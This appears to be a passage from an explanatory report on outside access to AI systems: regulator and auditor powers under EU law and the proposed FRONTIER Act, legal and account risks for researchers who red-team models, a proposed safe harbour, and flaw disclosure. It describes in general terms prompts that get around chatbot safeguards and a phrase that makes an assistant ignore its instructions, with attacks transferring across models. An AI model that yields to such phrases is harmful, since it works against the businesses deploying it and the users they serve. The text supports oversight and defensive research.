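| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | The European Commission may demand documents and access to the model | The Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
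| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | "Large" frontier developers | All materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | The developer, with a redacted version for officials and the public | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (proposed) | "Very large" frontier developers | The same, without redactions | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, with a redacted version for the public | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

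The Digital Services Act covers online platforms rather than AI models as such, but the algorithms that choose what people see on those platforms are AI systems. Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and must not obstruct the audit. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the auditor can't complete part of the audit, the report must identify that part and explain why. This is similar to the disclaimer of opinion that financial auditors use, and it prevents a platform that withholds evidence from keeping its refusal out of the report.

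Article 40 of the same law gives researchers a separate right to obtain data without the platform's consent. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data safe and will publish the results free of charge. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's health. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and it has to propose an alternative. The regulator rules on the objection, whereas an AI company that refuses an evaluator's request usually has the final say.

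Researchers don't need this vetting to request data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including failing to give researchers access to such data. A fine comes too late for the study that needed the data, but it gives platforms a financial reason not to refuse later requests.

### The Commission as evaluator

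The EU's AI Act gives access to the regulator, not to independent auditors. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who refuse.

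These rights are stronger than those most voluntary evaluators have obtained, but only the Commission can use them. The experts it appoints work on its behalf and must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may learn that an evaluation took place without seeing the results. The Commission also needs people who can design good tests and have time to read the source code it has a right to see.

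Developers can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The code makes two exceptions. A developer doesn't need external evaluators if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

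Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer is the first to decide whether they apply. A company that wanted to avoid outside evaluators could describe its new model as a minor variation on the last one, or offer terms so unattractive that no qualified evaluator applied. The Commission can question the company's use of an exception afterwards. How much access counts as adequate is also open to interpretation, so Charnock and colleagues tried to match their access levels to the code's wording.

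### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives from both major US parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

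In the bill's compliance audit, a third party checks once a year whether a large developer has followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The bill's second audit is meant to address this. A very large developer would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. The assessment would include the risks of models that the company uses only internally, which outsiders otherwise have great difficulty examining.

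In both audits, the developer may set security rules to protect its secrets but may not refuse access. For the compliance audit, it could forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, and require the auditor to work on its premises. For the second audit, the rules must be "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the report must describe any significant limit on what the auditor could see. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million for every day the violation continued, or $365 million a year, which is large enough to matter even to companies of this size. That is several hundred times the most an employer in New York City could pay for one continuing violation.

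The second audit also deals with two problems that evaluators had in 2026. The auditor sends the full report to the Commerce Department and the developer on the same day, so the developer can't tone it down first. If officials think the public version hides too much, they can ask the department to compare it with the original and rule on the redaction within 30 days. Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic could at best complain publicly about a redaction. The rules for the compliance audit are less clear. Under one clause, officials get a redacted copy, but another requires the developer to give the department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

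Under the bill, an auditor who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. Licensed auditors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over such a catastrophe, unless they had caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. This immunity should make it easier to find auditors for the riskiest systems, but it also removes one reason for them to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing their licence to keep them careful.

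Even with all this access, the auditor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is how the bill defines an acceptable level of risk. No audit can establish this with much confidence. An auditor can find out whether a monitoring system works, but has no agreed method for weighing, say, faster medical research against a small probability of a pandemic. The bill's scope is also narrow. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Wrong advice from the pharmacy's assistant or a biased hiring tool would almost certainly fall outside that scope.

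Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, would regulate auditing in other ways. SB 813 would let private organisations certify AI models and give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. A developer who found a certifier's demands excessive could go without the certificate. AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by auditors. That might improve the quality of auditors, but it wouldn't give them access to more information.

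### Testing without permission

Researchers who test a product without the company's consent can choose their own questions, but they usually need an account, which the company can close. Terms of service generally forbid users to elicit harmful content or bypass safeguards, which safety researchers have to attempt. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this research. They added that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research.

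Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, after he showed that its product could reproduce copyrighted images. A suspended researcher could lose hundreds of dollars in fees and could not easily open a new account, because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

Lawsuits are a less common but more frightening threat. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. It isn't clear how either law applies to someone who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Security researchers have faced legal action under the first law, and OpenAI argued in its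 dispute with *The New York Times* that the newspaper's tests of its model had amounted to hacking. That uncertainty may deter researchers without legal support, such as graduate students.

These risks affect both what outsiders learn and how much. Longpre and colleagues found that research was concentrated on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without risking an account suspension. Some researchers chose harmless topics over dangerous ones, or shared their most sensitive findings only with friends. The published record may therefore make a company with strict enforcement look safer than one that tolerates testing. The evidence for these effects is informal and comes from discussions among Longpre, the coauthors and their colleagues. They note that it excludes people who were deterred from doing such research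 at all, so the number of studies prevented is unknown.

### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and to restore any that the company suspends by mistake. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't help someone who has lost access to the model.

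In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service and, if they came across other people's private data, stop, report it and delete their copies. The company could not be the only judge of whether someone had acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw its protection from any researcher whose findings were embarrassing.

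A company can waive only its own claims. It can't protect a researcher from prosecution for generating images that are illegal to possess, or from a lawsuit by someone else. The proposed wording does, however, commit the company to stating publicly that the research was in good faith. Protection from criminal charges would have to come from governments. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but tests for bias or dangerous advice don't clearly count as security research.

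Companies could let universities or nonprofits decide in advance which researchers qualify for the technical safe harbour. Each institution would get its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who use Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could leave their enforcement as it is and offer a transparent appeal, ideally with an independent reviewer.

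### Could misusers claim protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection would depend on what people do, so someone who wants instructions for a weapon couldn't get it just by claiming to be a researcher. Anyone who used a harmful reply or never reported the flaw couldn't claim the safe harbour. Anything already illegal would remain so, and the company could still act against it.

This answer works well for lawsuits, because a court looks at the facts after the event. It works less well for account suspensions, which are supposed to stop people before they get what they want. If a company exempted every self-described researcher from its filters, it might learn who was lying only after giving them the instructions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling the two groups apart is the main difficulty, and they rely on the review, before or after, to do it.

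Appeals are hard to review reliably when few of them come from real researchers. Suppose a company suspends 20 researchers and 1,000 misusers who all appeal, and its reviewers judge 99 percent of cases correctly. They would restore the accounts of nearly all 20 researchers, but also of about ten misusers, so about a third of the restored accounts would belong to misusers. Approval in advance avoids much of this problem, since few misusers can get a university to vouch for them. But it excludes people like Southen, who had no institution behind him, and a company could accept only institutions that rarely criticise it. It seems best to use approval in advance for research on weapons and similar dangers, and appeals for topics such as bias or copyright, where a wrongly restored account can do much less damage.

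People who ignore the rules can also find most of these flaws. A criminal who loses an account can open another with a stolen credit card, while a researcher who respects the ban stops working. Without some protection for researchers, strict enforcement could leave misusers knowing more about a model's weaknesses than the people who want to fix them.

### What companies have adopted

By March 2024, several companies had safe harbours for traditional security research, such as finding ways to break into other people's accounts. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, although it remained unclear exactly which activities this covered. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, the condition that Longpre and colleagues most wanted to remove. They found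 an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three of the seven companies they compared: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

The EU's code of practice has since gone further in one respect. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who test a released model and publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow conditions much like those in the proposal. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission. But the promise not to retaliate appears in a passage about evaluators the company has given access to, so it probably doesn't protect someone who starts testing on an ordinary account. Meta declined to sign the code.

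### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

A researcher who safely finds a flaw still has to decide whom to tell. Suppose someone discovers a phrase that makes the pharmacy's assistant ignore its instructions. The pharmacy can block the phrase on its own website, but the weakness is in the rented model, so every other company renting that model has it too. The phrase may also work on other developers' models, as attacks optimised on open models did on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Reporting the phrase only to the pharmacy leaves most of the affected users exposed, but publishing it at once lets people misuse it on any vulnerable system before anyone has fixed the weakness.

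*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for such cases, modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. Researchers would use a standard form to record which system they tested, what they did and what went wrong, so that the recipient could reproduce the problem. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and protect the people who report them. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer and business that might be affected.

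A collection of such reports would help auditors by showing which failures outsiders had already found and how long each company took to respond. It would need careful handling, since people could use descriptions of unfixed flaws to misuse the systems. Flaws in language models are also often harder to fix than bugs in ordinary software. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the attack no longer works, but a developer who trains a model to refuse one phrase may find that a slightly different one still succeeds. A 90-day deadline may therefore pass before there is a reliable fix, and the researcher then has to decide whether users are better off knowing about the flaw.
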